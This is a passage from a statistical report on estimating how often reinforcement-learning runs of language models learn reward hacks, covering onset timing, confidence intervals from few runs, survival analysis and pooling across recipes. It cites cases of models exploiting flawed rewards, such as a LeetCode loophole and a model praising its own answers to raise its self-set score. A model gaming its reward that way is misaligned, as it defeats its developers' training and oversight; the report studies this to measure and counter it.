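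Prime Intellect also measured how much the hidden reward varied within each group. It defines takeoff as the point at which the share of responses containing the word passes one half and stays above it. In every run that hacked, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when 34 to 58 percent of responses contained the word. This timing follows mostly from arithmetic, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability h has variance h(1 − h), which is largest at one half. The peak also comes too late to serve as a warning. But it does show that the word spread across many prompts at a similar pace. If the model had always used the word on half the prompts and never on the rest, the variance within every group would have been zero.

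A run may also change suddenly because training reorganizes the policy, rather than amplifying a behavior that the model already sometimes showed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tests a theory in which training moves from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well. In a small grid world, the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped in sharp steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

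Researchers can test whether constant selection explains an abrupt change by plotting the log-odds of hacking over time. Constant selection produces a straight line, so a sharp upward bend would suggest another cause. That cause need not be a reorganization, because the line also bends upward if selection strengthens as the exploit becomes more common.

### How a run can miss an exploit for good

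A run can miss an exploit because training ends too soon, or because the learning rate falls too low before the last step. Under the logistic model, a run reaches t50 when the selection strengths of all its steps add up to ln((1 − p)/p), which is 7.0 for the LeetCode exploit. At a constant strength of 0.07, that takes 100 steps. If the strength instead starts at 0.07 and falls with the learning rate, along a cosine schedule that reaches zero at step 200, the total reaches 7.0 only at the end of the run. If the exploit had started half as common, the run would never reach t50.

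Exploration can also narrow before the model finds the exploit. Probabilities add up to one, so when updates favor one approach, they take probability away from others, which can include exploits the model hasn't tried. Suppose an exploit starts at one in 100,000 and becomes 1 percent rarer at every step. With 256 rollouts per step, a run samples the exploit an average of 0.256 times, however long training lasts, so about 77 percent of runs never find it. If the probability stayed at one in 100,000, more than 99 percent of runs would find it within 2,000 steps.

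Even after a model discovers an exploit, honest solutions can keep it from spreading. When both earn full reward on a problem, GRPO reinforces them equally and makes failed attempts less likely, so on average the ratio of exploits to honest solutions doesn't change. If 20 percent of the answers to a problem start out correct and 0.09 percent contain the exploit, the exploit's share rises to only about 0.45 percent by the time the failures have disappeared. Every rollout then earns the same reward, so learning on that problem stops.

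For the exploit to become dominant, the model has to use it increasingly often on problems it can't solve honestly and then start using it on the rest. The outcome then depends on whether hacking spreads before the model learns to solve most of the problems. This could explain why only six of ten runs learned to hack on the easier LeetCode problems, and why the other four still didn't hack when training continued. Chance can also affect the outcome, because when two strategies earn equal rewards, nothing reverses a random shift in how often the model uses each one.

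A rival strategy doesn't have to be honest. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer" for dynamics in which an early lead tends to grow. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B on questions mostly about the model itself and let it set its own reward by rating each answer from 0 to 9. The project included 60 runs, 30 with each of two wordings of the rating question. All started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, but ended up with different personas. Some claimed to have feelings, while at least one learned to praise its own answer as a complete, top-scoring draft.

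Zhong calls this a toy project, and the reward changed along with the model, which probably made the runs differ more than they would have with a fixed reward. Still, when a flaw can be exploited in many ways, each run may learn a different exploit, which can then crowd out the others.

A rare strategy can also beat common ones if the training tasks are varied enough. The toy model in *Physics of RL* compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviors that earn high reward without such reasoning. More diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when its starting probability is lower. Diversity probably helps because reward-seeking works on every task, so all of training reinforces it, while a narrower habit is reinforced only on the tasks it fits. When starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates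 and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. This result comes from a mathematical model and doesn't show where the boundary lies for real language models.

### Thresholds in capability and splits between seeds

Reward hacking can also look abrupt across different models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards and varied their capability, for example by changing the size of the network. In some environments, the agents' behavior changed sharply and the true reward dropped once capability passed a threshold. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, more capable agents learned to block cars from merging onto a highway, which kept the traffic already there moving fast while the blocked cars waited.

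When a plot compares networks of different sizes, each point comes from a different training setup. A sudden drop between two sizes doesn't show that any run changed suddenly, since the larger agent might have adopted the exploit gradually during training.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer another explanation for sudden jumps with model size. They trained small language models with many random seeds and found that scores on some tasks fell into two clusters, one for runs that had learned the skill and one for runs that had not. The probability that a run learned the skill changed gradually with model size, but a comparison using one seed per size could show a sudden jump. Their experiments concerned ordinary skills, but the same reasoning applies to exploits.

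Suppose four models of increasing size have a 30, 45, 55 and 70 percent chance of learning to hack in a given run. The typical run is clean for the two smaller models and hacks for the two larger ones, so a plot of medians would show an abrupt jump. A team that trained each model once would have about a 39 percent chance of seeing only clean runs up to some size and only hacking runs above it. The team could easily mistake this for a capability threshold, although the probability of hacking rises by only 10 to 15 points from one size to the next.

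A steep rise within each run can contribute to a split between seeds, but only if the runs rise at very different times. With a selection strength of 0.07, a run spends 63 steps between hack rates of 10 and 90 percent. If the runs' t50 values were spread evenly over 600 steps, only about one run in ten would be between those rates at a typical moment, and the rest would look either clean or fully hacked. If all the t50 values fell within 20 steps of each other, every run would look much the same by the end of training, however steep the curves were. A sudden rise in one run is therefore weak evidence that another seed would have stayed clean.

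## What does a single observed run reveal about the probability?

Once an experimenter fixes a threshold and a number of steps, a finished run either reached onset or did not. For estimating the per-run probability p, each run is therefore like one toss of a coin with an unknown bias.

The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, turns the number of hacks observed into a range for p. The 95 percent version excludes any p that would give less than a 2.5 percent chance of at least that many hacks, or less than a 2.5 percent chance of at most that many. If the only run hacked, the interval is 2.5 to 100 percent. It excludes a p of 1 percent, for example, because a hack would then have only a 1 percent chance of occurring. The upper limit is 100 percent because no value of p is too high to produce a hack. If the only run was clean, the same reasoning gives a range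 from 0 to 97.5 percent.

Whether or not the run hacks, the range includes every probability between 2.5 and 97.5 percent. One run therefore isn't enough to tell a recipe that hacks in 1 of 30 runs from one that hacks in 29 of 30.

### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing what someone believed about p before the run. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has a mean of a/(a + b). A hack adds 1 to a, and a clean run adds 1 to b. The uniform prior, under which all values of p are equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). One hack turns it into Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 2/3 and a 95 percent interval from 16 to 99 percent. One clean run turns it into Beta(1, 2), which has a mean of 1/3 and a 95 percent interval from 1 to 84 percent.

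These ranges are narrower than the exact intervals only because the prior contributed information. Other priors give very different answers:

| Belief before the run | Prior mean | Mean after one hack | Mean after one clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of p is equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Recipes hack nearly always or nearly never: Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| p is close to one half: Beta(10, 10) | 50% | 52% | 48% |
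| Hacking is uncommon: Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Hacking is rare: Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The first three priors have the same mean, but after one hack their estimates of p range from 52 to 92 percent. The uniform prior isn't neutral, since it assigns only a 1 percent chance to p being below 1 percent.

People with different priors can still agree on the factor by which a run shifts the odds between two particular values of p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this factor, the likelihood ratio, to measure the evidence from safety tests. A hack is 30 times as likely if p is 60 percent as if it is 2 percent, so a single hack is good evidence against hacking being very rare. But a clean run is only about 2.5 times as likely if p is 2 percent as if it is 60 percent, so a single clean run is weak evidence against hacking being common.

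### Why more rollouts do not replace more runs

A 200-step run in the LeetCode experiments produces 51,200 rollouts, but they should be counted as one observation because the rollouts late in training come from weights with a shared history. Most of those later rollouts hack if the model has learned the exploit, and almost none do otherwise.

The effective sample size measures how many independent rollouts, each from a different run, would estimate the recipe's average hack rate as precisely as n rollouts from one run:

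effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two rollouts from the same run. It equals the variance of the hack rate across runs divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average hack rate. It is 0 if every run has the same hack rate and 1 if each run hacks either always or never. The effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, however large n is. At r = 0.9, ten rollouts from one run give as much information as 1.10 independent rollouts, and 51,200 give as much as 1.11.

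The correlation changes during training. The table below applies the formula to the five invented runs from the start of this report, treating them as the whole population of runs.

| Step | Average hack rate | r | Largest possible effective sample size from one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.008 | 125 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 150 | 33% | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 43% | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Before the first update, all runs share the same model, so r is 0 and extra rollouts from one run are as informative as rollouts from new runs. By step 200, unlimited rollouts from one run provide only as much information as 1.3 rollouts from separate runs.

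Even that figure is too high for estimating p, because it applies to the average hack rate. In *Steering RL Training*, the three penalty runs with the 90 percent accurate monitor hacked 15 percent of the time on average. If the one run that learned to hack did so in 45 percent of its answers and the other two never did, r is about 0.35 and the limit is 2.8. That one run is still only one yes-or-no observation of whether this recipe produces a run that learns to hack. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. For Kaur, an independent trial means restarting the procedure with no shared state.

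Correlations this high occur in practice. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge each of 250 answers ten times. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When a statistical model ignored the correlation, its 95 percent intervals for one of the error rates excluded the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings.

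The usual remedy for correlated observations is a clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for benchmarks with groups of related questions. On one reading benchmark, it was three times the ordinary standard error. But the method estimates the correlation by comparing groups, and a single run is only one group. Miller's formula gives a standard error of almost exactly zero for one run, because the deviations from the run's own average cancel out. This would suggest near-perfect precision, even though one run can't show how results vary across seeds.

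### Results that held for one run only

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, such as one set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. Most research on the language model BERT had relied on a few released sets of weights. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT 25 more times, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. The original model scored above all 25 on one benchmark and below them on another. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this, but a researcher with only the original could not have known that its scores were unusual.

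Retesting a trained model gives more evidence about that model, but not about the recipe that produced it. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, researchers trained two models to reach for a ball, using the same recipe and the same 100 demonstrations but different seeds. One model succeeded in six of ten attempts and the other in none. The researchers retested the second model, and it again failed all ten attempts.

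A significance test can also miss variation between seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* reports that with one seed, a larger training set reduced the error by one percentage point, with an interval that excluded zero, but the improvement disappeared with new seeds. The tests in *Steering RL Training* use three seeds, but they average the seeds' scores on each problem and then compare problems. If one of the three seeds hacks on most problems, the average rises on most problems, so the result can be highly significant even though it depends on a single run.

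Researchers keep relying on single runs because retraining is expensive. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes that testing a model on many episodes costs little compared with retraining it, and most of the paper's results use one model.

### What one run does show

A single hacked run is enough to prove that the model can find the exploit under that recipe, provided someone has checked that the behavior really is an exploit.

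The run's log also shows which problems the exploit appeared on first, what reward it earned there and how quickly it spread. It can also show the hack rate before onset. The run's thousands of rollouts all count as data for that estimate, because it concerns only this run. A starting rate measured before any training applies to every run of the recipe.

These details can change what a single hack implies about p. The LeetCode exploit was common enough before training that nearly every run would sample it early, so other runs would differ mainly in whether the exploit spreads.

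Now suppose the log shows that the exploit first appeared at step 140, after about 36,000 rollouts, and then took over. If its probability per rollout was constant until then, the best estimate is one in 36,000, which would give a 200-step run about a 76 percent chance of sampling it. But that estimate comes from a single waiting time, so the 95 percent interval for that chance runs from 4 to 99 percent, hardly narrower than the interval that ignores the log.

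### Borrowing evidence from similar recipes

A team with one run of its own may know of other runs with similar recipes. It can use them in its prior, but it has to decide how much weight to give each one.

Suppose a team wanted to estimate p, the probability that a run hacks, on the easier LeetCode problems, and used the ten unmonitored runs on hard problems, all of which hacked. If the team started from a uniform prior and counted each of those runs in full, its estimate would be 92 percent, and one run without hacking on the easier problems would lower it only to 85 percent. If the team counted each as a tenth of a run, its estimate would start at 67 percent and fall to 50 percent after one run without hacking. In the actual experiment, six of ten runs on the easier problems hacked.

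The weight given to the other recipe's runs should depend on how much p varies between recipes like these. The team can learn this only from several recipes with several runs each. Giving the other recipe's runs full weight makes sense only if the team has no reason to expect one recipe to hack more than the other. Here the team did have a reason to expect a difference, because GRPO usually reinforces hacks less on easier problems.

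Runs of a related setup can be better evidence about a recipe than a few runs of the recipe itself. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median t50 for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five runs of each target recipe. The small and large runs used the same problems, loophole, reward and algorithm, and the simulator also used answers the larger model gave before training. This supports using runs of one model size as evidence about another in the same environment, at least for predicting when hacking takes over.

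Matching runs by their starting hack rate alone isn't enough, since Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting rate could take longer to reach onset. Borrowing an estimate from a different model family is even riskier, because EleutherAI found a gap between GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.

*The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language-model tutors, reports a result from one run per condition. The researchers argue that a fluke is implausible because the tutoring collapsed in every test case, at every LoRA adapter size they tried, and again on 200 cases outside the training data. I think the argument works because of the adapter sizes. Each size required a separate training run, so the collapse happened repeatedly in similar recipes, while the 200 extra cases only tested the same models again.

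### Runs that get written up because they hacked

The calculations so far assume that someone would have reported the run no matter how it ended. This is often false, as with the anecdotes about game-playing agents.

Suppose 20 teams each train the same recipe once, and a team publishes only if its run hacks.

| True per-run probability | Expected number of reports | Chance of at least one report | Share of published runs that hacked |
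|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 100% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 100% |
| 20% | 4 | 99% | 100% |
| 60% | 12 | nearly 100% | 100% |

Suppose p is 5 percent and one team reports a hack. A reader who treats the report as an ordinary single run, with a uniform prior, will estimate p at 67 percent. If the reader knows that 19 other teams trained the same recipe and saw no hack, the data are one hack in 20 runs. The estimate then falls to 9 percent, and the exact interval is 0.1 to 25 percent.

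A reader might instead know that 20 teams tried but not how many saw a hack. The reader then learns from the report only that at least one team did, which is likely for any p above a few percent. The report raises the estimate of p from 50 percent to just 52 percent, so it provides almost no information about how often the exploit appears.

Selection also occurs within a run when researchers define the exploit after seeing it. If a recipe has 30 possible exploits and each independently has a 3 percent chance of appearing in a run, about 60 percent of runs will contain at least one. A report about one of these runs could easily make its particular exploit seem common.

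Geneticists face the same problem when they estimate penetrance, the share of people with a gene variant who develop the disease. They often find a variant by studying someone who is already ill. *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* (Paterson, Seok and colleagues, 2023) simulated pairs of siblings recruited in this way. When the true penetrance was 5 percent, counting the carriers who were ill gave estimates above 70 percent. A common correction leaves out the person who led researchers to each family. When the true penetrance was 50 percent, this correction lowered the average estimate from 88 to 50 percent, as long as a family's chance of recruitment was proportional to its number of ill carriers.

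A team that sees a hack can estimate the probability that the recipe produces one by training it a fixed number of additional times and counting only the new runs. If the true probability is 5 percent and the team does four more runs, the estimate will average 5 percent without the original run, but 24 percent with it.

This corrects the estimate for one recipe, but the recipes that come to a team's attention may also be unusually prone to hacking. Similarly, *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers* reports that a genetic variant may carry a higher risk for people with an affected close relative, even in a population not selected for illness. A survey of recipes known to have produced a hack could therefore overestimate how often typical recipes produce one, even if researchers reran each recipe many times.

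Selective publication can also hide hacking. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked." Suppose 20 teams each test a useless countermeasure once, on a training recipe that leads to hacking in 60 percent of runs. On average, eight teams will see no hacking and could publish the countermeasure as a success.

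## How can the probability and the onset time be estimated from a few runs?

Most studies train two to ten runs, which is too few to estimate the per-run probability p precisely but enough to rule out some values. The calculation is simplest when no run hacks, which is also the result a team hopes for.

### What clean runs rule out

If each run hacks with probability p, then n independent runs all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p makes this unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would occur only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

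upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs, with no hacks | 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not useful |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
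| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

These bounds are one-sided, so they are slightly lower than the upper ends of the two-sided exact intervals (97.5 percent after one clean run).

Three clean runs are compatible with a recipe that hacks in more than half of its runs. For example, all three runs that screened with the exact monitor in the forum post *Steering RL Training* stayed clean, but 40 percent of such runs hacked in the later experiments, which is well within the 63 percent bound.

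The bound also assumes that the runs vary in everything that would vary in practice. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) used training to correct specific mistakes made by a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites, such as failing to click a "Remote" filter on a job site. The correction never failed badly in 24 runs trained on different subsamples of one batch of data, which gives a bound of 12 percent. But when each run used a freshly collected batch, the correction failed almost completely in three of ten runs. The 12 percent bound applied only to training on the original batch. Similarly, if a team uses the same data, prompt order or LoRA starting values in all its runs, its bound applies only to training with those choices.

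### How many runs it takes to see a rare outcome

The same formula shows how many runs a team needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing an outcome at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one run discover the hack, 5 runs are needed if the probability p that a run discovers it is 50 percent, 14 if p is 20 percent, 29 at 10 percent, 59 at 5 percent and 299 at 1 percent. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 hours of A100 processor time, so 299 runs would take about 14,700 hours. Their entire dataset of 325 runs, nearly two-thirds of them with a much smaller model, took about 9,000 hours.

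Seeing an outcome once gives only a very rough estimate of its probability. If one of 29 runs hacks, the exact 95 percent interval for the hacking probability p is 0.1 to 18 percent. Six of the ten runs on the easier LeetCode problems hacked, which gives an interval of 26 to 88 percent. Estimating a probability near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs.

### Comparing two recipes

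Often a team cares less about p itself than about whether a countermeasure lowers it. Fisher's exact test is designed for small counts like these. It starts from the assumption that the countermeasure makes no difference, so that the same number of runs would have hacked anyway and chance alone decided which group they were in. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a split at least as unlikely as the observed one. (This p-value is a different quantity from the per-run probability p.)

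Suppose all three runs without a countermeasure hack and none of the three runs with it do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs hack. One puts all three hacks in the first group and another puts all three in the second, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per group. With four runs per group, there are 70 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 therefore takes at least four runs per group, and with exactly four, every run in one group must hack and none in the other.

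The table applies the test to published comparisons. The first four rows come from *Steering RL Training*, the fifth from the later ten-seed experiments, and the last from the HACKTRACE experiment with a penalty for dishonest-looking answers.

| Comparison | Runs that hacked | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure or exact-monitor penalty | 3 of 3, 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| Language-model judge: screening or penalty | 2 of 3, 0 of 3 | 0.40 |
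| Probe: screening or penalty | 1 of 3, 0 of 3 | 1.00 |
| No countermeasure or any penalty | 3 of 3, 1 of 15 | 0.005 |
| Hard or easy problems, no monitor | 10 of 10, 6 of 10 | 0.09 |
| HACKTRACE: no penalty or penalty | 7 of 10, 2 of 10 | 0.07 |

Each condition in the post had too few runs for any outcome to show a significant difference on its own. Pooling the five kinds of penalty gives strong evidence that penalties reduce hacking, but it doesn't show which monitor works best with a penalty, and it could hide one monitor that fails badly among four that work.

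The last two rows include too few runs to be read as negative results. If the true probabilities of hacking were 100 percent on the hard problems and 60 percent on the easy ones, ten runs of each would give a p-value below 0.05 only 37 percent of the time, and it would take 16 runs of each to raise this above 80 percent. Starting from uniform priors, a Bayesian calculation gives a probability between 98 and 99 percent that easier problems reduce hacking, and a probability in the same range that the HACKTRACE penalty does. These numbers depend on the prior, but they show that a p-value of 0.07 or 0.09 can still be considerable evidence of an effect. Wong and colleagues also found less hacking on easier problems in runs with monitors, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference between easy and hard problems.

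In a more typical comparison, where a countermeasure lowers the probability from 60 to 20 percent, a team needs about 28 runs per group for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. It should also choose the number of runs in advance. Sahu and Pandey tested their corrected models on three tasks with five attempts per model, saw an improvement on one task, and then added attempts on that task, partly to reach significance. They ended with 8 successes in 20 attempts against 0 in 15, with a p-value of 0.006. Adding data only where early results look good makes false positives more common than the p-value indicates. After a promising three-run comparison, a team can avoid this problem by planning a second comparison of fixed size and calculating the p-value from the new runs alone.

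### Recent advice on the number of seeds

Two works from July 2026 give explicit rules for choosing the number of seeds. Verma uses a standard formula for comparing two average scores, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of Δ:

runs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs that differ only in their seed, not between checkpoints of one run or between test questions. With a σ of 5 percentage points, a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per group to detect, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. A caption in the book describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the formula and the table above that caption both give 16.

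That σ is far too small for all-or-nothing hacking. If half of a recipe's runs end with a hack rate near zero and half near 100 percent, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, and detecting a 20-point change in the average rate takes about 98 runs per group.

Verma also suggests reducing σ, which sometimes takes fewer resources than adding runs. In one of the book's experiments, storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision cut σ to about a third and the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Reducing σ this way doesn't work for a count of hacking runs. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), so better measurement can't reduce it while p stays the same.

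Sahu and Pandey could show with five or fewer runs that their training had some effect, because the untrained model almost never performed the correct action. But they would need about 46 runs of each to distinguish two of their unstable corrections, whose success rates differed by about 18 points with a standard deviation of about 30. Likewise, one verified hack shows that a recipe can produce hacks, but comparing how often two recipes do so may take dozens of runs.

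Researchers don't yet follow either rule. *DAGent* and *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find items on a screen, both use three seeds for their GRPO experiments. The three *WinDOM* runs differed in accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark. Three runs may be adequate for a score that varies so little, but an outcome with a 10 percent probability per run would appear in none of the three 73 percent of the time. The number of runs needed also depends on what the researchers measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between three seeds was larger than the effect of any change tested to the data or recipe, yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended.

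### Onset as survival data

Counting the runs that hack discards the time at which hacking began in each. It also requires runs of equal length, but lengths often differ because some runs crash and others stop when the budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and they developed a set of methods called survival analysis to handle it. These methods work for any event that some subjects have not yet experienced. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies them to language-model agents that can wait for a larger reward, with giving in as the event. For reward hacking, the subject is a run, and the event is onset at a stated threshold.

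The Kaplan-Meier estimator counts each run only for as long as it was observed. If a run crashes at step 150 without having hacked, we know that it was clean until then, but not whether it would have stayed clean until step 200. At each step where a run starts hacking, the estimator takes the runs that were still clean and still training just before that step and calculates the share that stayed clean. Multiplying these shares up to a given step gives the estimated probability that a run stays clean through that step.

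The table below works through ten invented runs of one recipe, each planned to last 400 steps.

| Step | What happened | Clean runs still training just before | Share that stayed clean | Estimated probability of being clean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | onset | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 120 | onset | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 150 | one run crashed | 8 | no onset | 80% |
| 160 | onset | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 200 | onset | 6 | 5/6 | 57% |
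| 220 | one run ran out of budget | 5 | no onset | 57% |
| 260 | onset | 4 | 3/4 | 43% |
| 400 | three runs finished clean | 3 | no onset | 43% |

The estimated probability of onset within 400 steps is therefore 57 percent. Counting the two interrupted runs as clean would give five in ten, or 50 percent, which is too low because either run might have hacked later. Leaving them out would give five in eight, or 63 percent, but would ignore the 370 clean steps they completed. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate this estimator's standard error, gives a 95 percent interval from 23 to 91 percent. This interval is only approximate with ten runs. If no run hacks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the zero-event bound is the right one to use.

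The estimator assumes that interruptions are unrelated to hacking. A power failure satisfies this assumption. But if the run at step 150 crashed because its answers had turned into garbled text, it may never have been able to hack, and if a researcher stopped it because its reward looked suspicious, it may have been about to start hacking. To check how much this matters, the team can calculate the share of runs that hack under both extremes. It is 50 percent if neither interrupted run would have hacked and 70 percent if both would have.

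### The bias from treating the last step as the onset

A common shortcut is to record a censored run's last step as its onset, as Deng and colleagues do to score their predictions. In the example, the recorded onsets would be 90, 120, 150, 160, 200, 220, 260, 400, 400 and 400.

| Method | Median onset | Mean onset |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out censored runs | 160 | 166 |
| Record the last step as the onset | 210 | 240 |
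| Kaplan-Meier | 260 | can't be estimated |

Recording the last step of a censored run, one that ended before any hacking appeared, as its onset time makes the estimated onset too early. Leaving censored runs out makes the estimate even earlier, because they are the runs that went longest without hacking.

If the three clean runs had continued to step 800 without hacking, the recorded mean would have risen from 240 to 360, but the Kaplan-Meier median would still be 260. Recording a clean run's last step as its onset time can also hide differences between recipes. If one recipe produces no hacks in ten 400-step runs and another produces hacks in four of ten, both have a recorded median of 400.

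The restricted mean survival time is a version of the mean that avoids the problem. It is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve up to a chosen step. Here it is 271, so a run of this recipe stays clean for an average of 271 of its first 400 steps. The shortcut gives the same number when every censored run reaches the planned last step, but it is wrong to call that number an average onset.

Onset times can also reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the counts. If every run of two recipes hacks, Fisher's test finds no difference, even if one recipe takes twice as long. The log-rank test compares the number of onsets in each group with the number expected given how many of the group's runs were still clean at each onset. On the LeetCode problems, Wong and colleagues report that hacking began 70 steps later on average with the easy dataset than with the hard one (p < 0.001). This is much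 stronger statistical evidence than the counts of six and ten hacking runs. However, interpreting an average delay requires knowing how the runs that never hacked were handled.

### The hazard and runs that never hack

The hazard is the probability that a run reaches onset at a given step if it hasn't done so already. The ten invented runs completed 2,400 steps in total before onset or censoring, and had five onsets, so the average hazard is about 0.2 percent per step. It wasn't the same throughout:

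| Steps | Clean steps observed | Onsets | Onsets per 100 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 990 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 101–200 | 730 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 201–300 | 380 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 301–400 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

How the hazard changes over training can suggest why runs differ. If an exploit is very rare but spreads quickly once the model samples it, the hazard should be roughly constant, because each step has the same small chance of discovery. If the exploit is common from the start but takes about 100 steps to spread, the hazard should be close to zero at first and then rise sharply. The five onsets in the table are too few to distinguish these patterns from chance.

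With more runs, a team could model how the hazard depends on the step, the learning rate or the difficulty of the problems. *Delay-of-Gratification* does this for its agents using logistic regression, with one row of data per agent per time step. The number of events limits what such a model can estimate, so the large number of rows can be misleading. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per predictor, so ten runs with five onsets wouldn't support even one predictor.

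Standard survival models assume that every subject would eventually experience the event. Some runs may never hack, for instance because the model learned to solve the problems honestly first. A cure model, named after patients who recover permanently, allows for this:

probability of being clean at step t = c + (1 − c) × S(t)

Here c is the share of runs that would never hack, and S(t) is the probability that a run that would eventually hack has not done so by step t.

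The ten runs are consistent with either a constant hazard or a group of runs that never hacks. If the hazard is constant, 57 percent of runs hack by step 400 and 81 percent by step 800. If the three clean runs belong to a group that never hacks, the share stays at 57 percent however long training lasts. More 400-step runs would do little to distinguish these explanations, but extending the three clean runs would help, because under a constant hazard there is only an 8 percent chance that all three would stay clean for another 400 steps.

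The same calculation works for the easy LeetCode runs, which were extended to 800 steps. If each of the four clean runs had faced the same 60 percent chance of hacking in the second half as in the first, all four would have stayed clean, as they did, only about 3 percent of the time. The hazard therefore very likely fell, whether because of the falling learning rate or honest solutions. In a cure model, a run that "never" hacks is one that would never hack under that recipe, including its learning-rate schedule.

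### Pooling related recipes

When a team trains many similar recipes a few times each, a hierarchical model can estimate from the data how much weight each recipe should give to the others' runs. Each recipe has its own p, and these values come from a shared distribution that the model also estimates. If the shared distribution is a Beta distribution with mean m, the estimate for a recipe is

(hacking runs + κm) / (runs + κ)

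κ (kappa) works like a number of extra runs taken from the other recipes. It is larger when the recipes behave more alike.

Suppose a team trains each of five related recipes ten times, and 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6 of the runs hack. The mean hacking rate is 40 percent. If all five recipes had a p of 40 percent, chance would give their observed rates a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.024. The actual variance is 0.045, so the recipes probably differ somewhat, and choosing κ to match the excess variance gives about 9.3. The team then trains a sixth recipe three times and sees no hacking.

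| Recipe | Runs that hacked | Separate estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 10% | 24% |
| B | 3 of 10 | 30% | 35% |
| C | 4 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| D and E | 6 of 10 each | 60% | 50% |
| F | 0 of 3 | 0% | 30% |

Pooling changes the estimate most for recipe F, which has the least data of its own. Recipe F resembles five other recipes that all produced hacks, so an estimate of 30 percent is more believable than zero.

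The method's weak point is its estimate of κ. Five recipes with exactly the same p would vary at least this much about 11 percent of the time, so the recipes may not differ at all, in which case recipe F's estimate would be close to 40 percent. A full Bayesian analysis gives κ its own prior, so the estimates reflect this uncertainty. It works better with more recipes, even if that means fewer runs of each.

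If some recipes use easier problems or longer training, the model should include those differences as predictors. Otherwise it will pull the estimate for an unusually dangerous recipe toward the average. For example, if all three runs of recipe F had hacked, its pooled estimate would have been only 55 percent.

### Averages that hide rare outcomes

Researchers usually plot several seeds by averaging their learning curves and shading a band around the average. For the ten invented runs, the average hack rate would climb gradually between steps 90 and 260, even if every run that hacked went from almost never hacking to almost always hacking within a few dozen steps.

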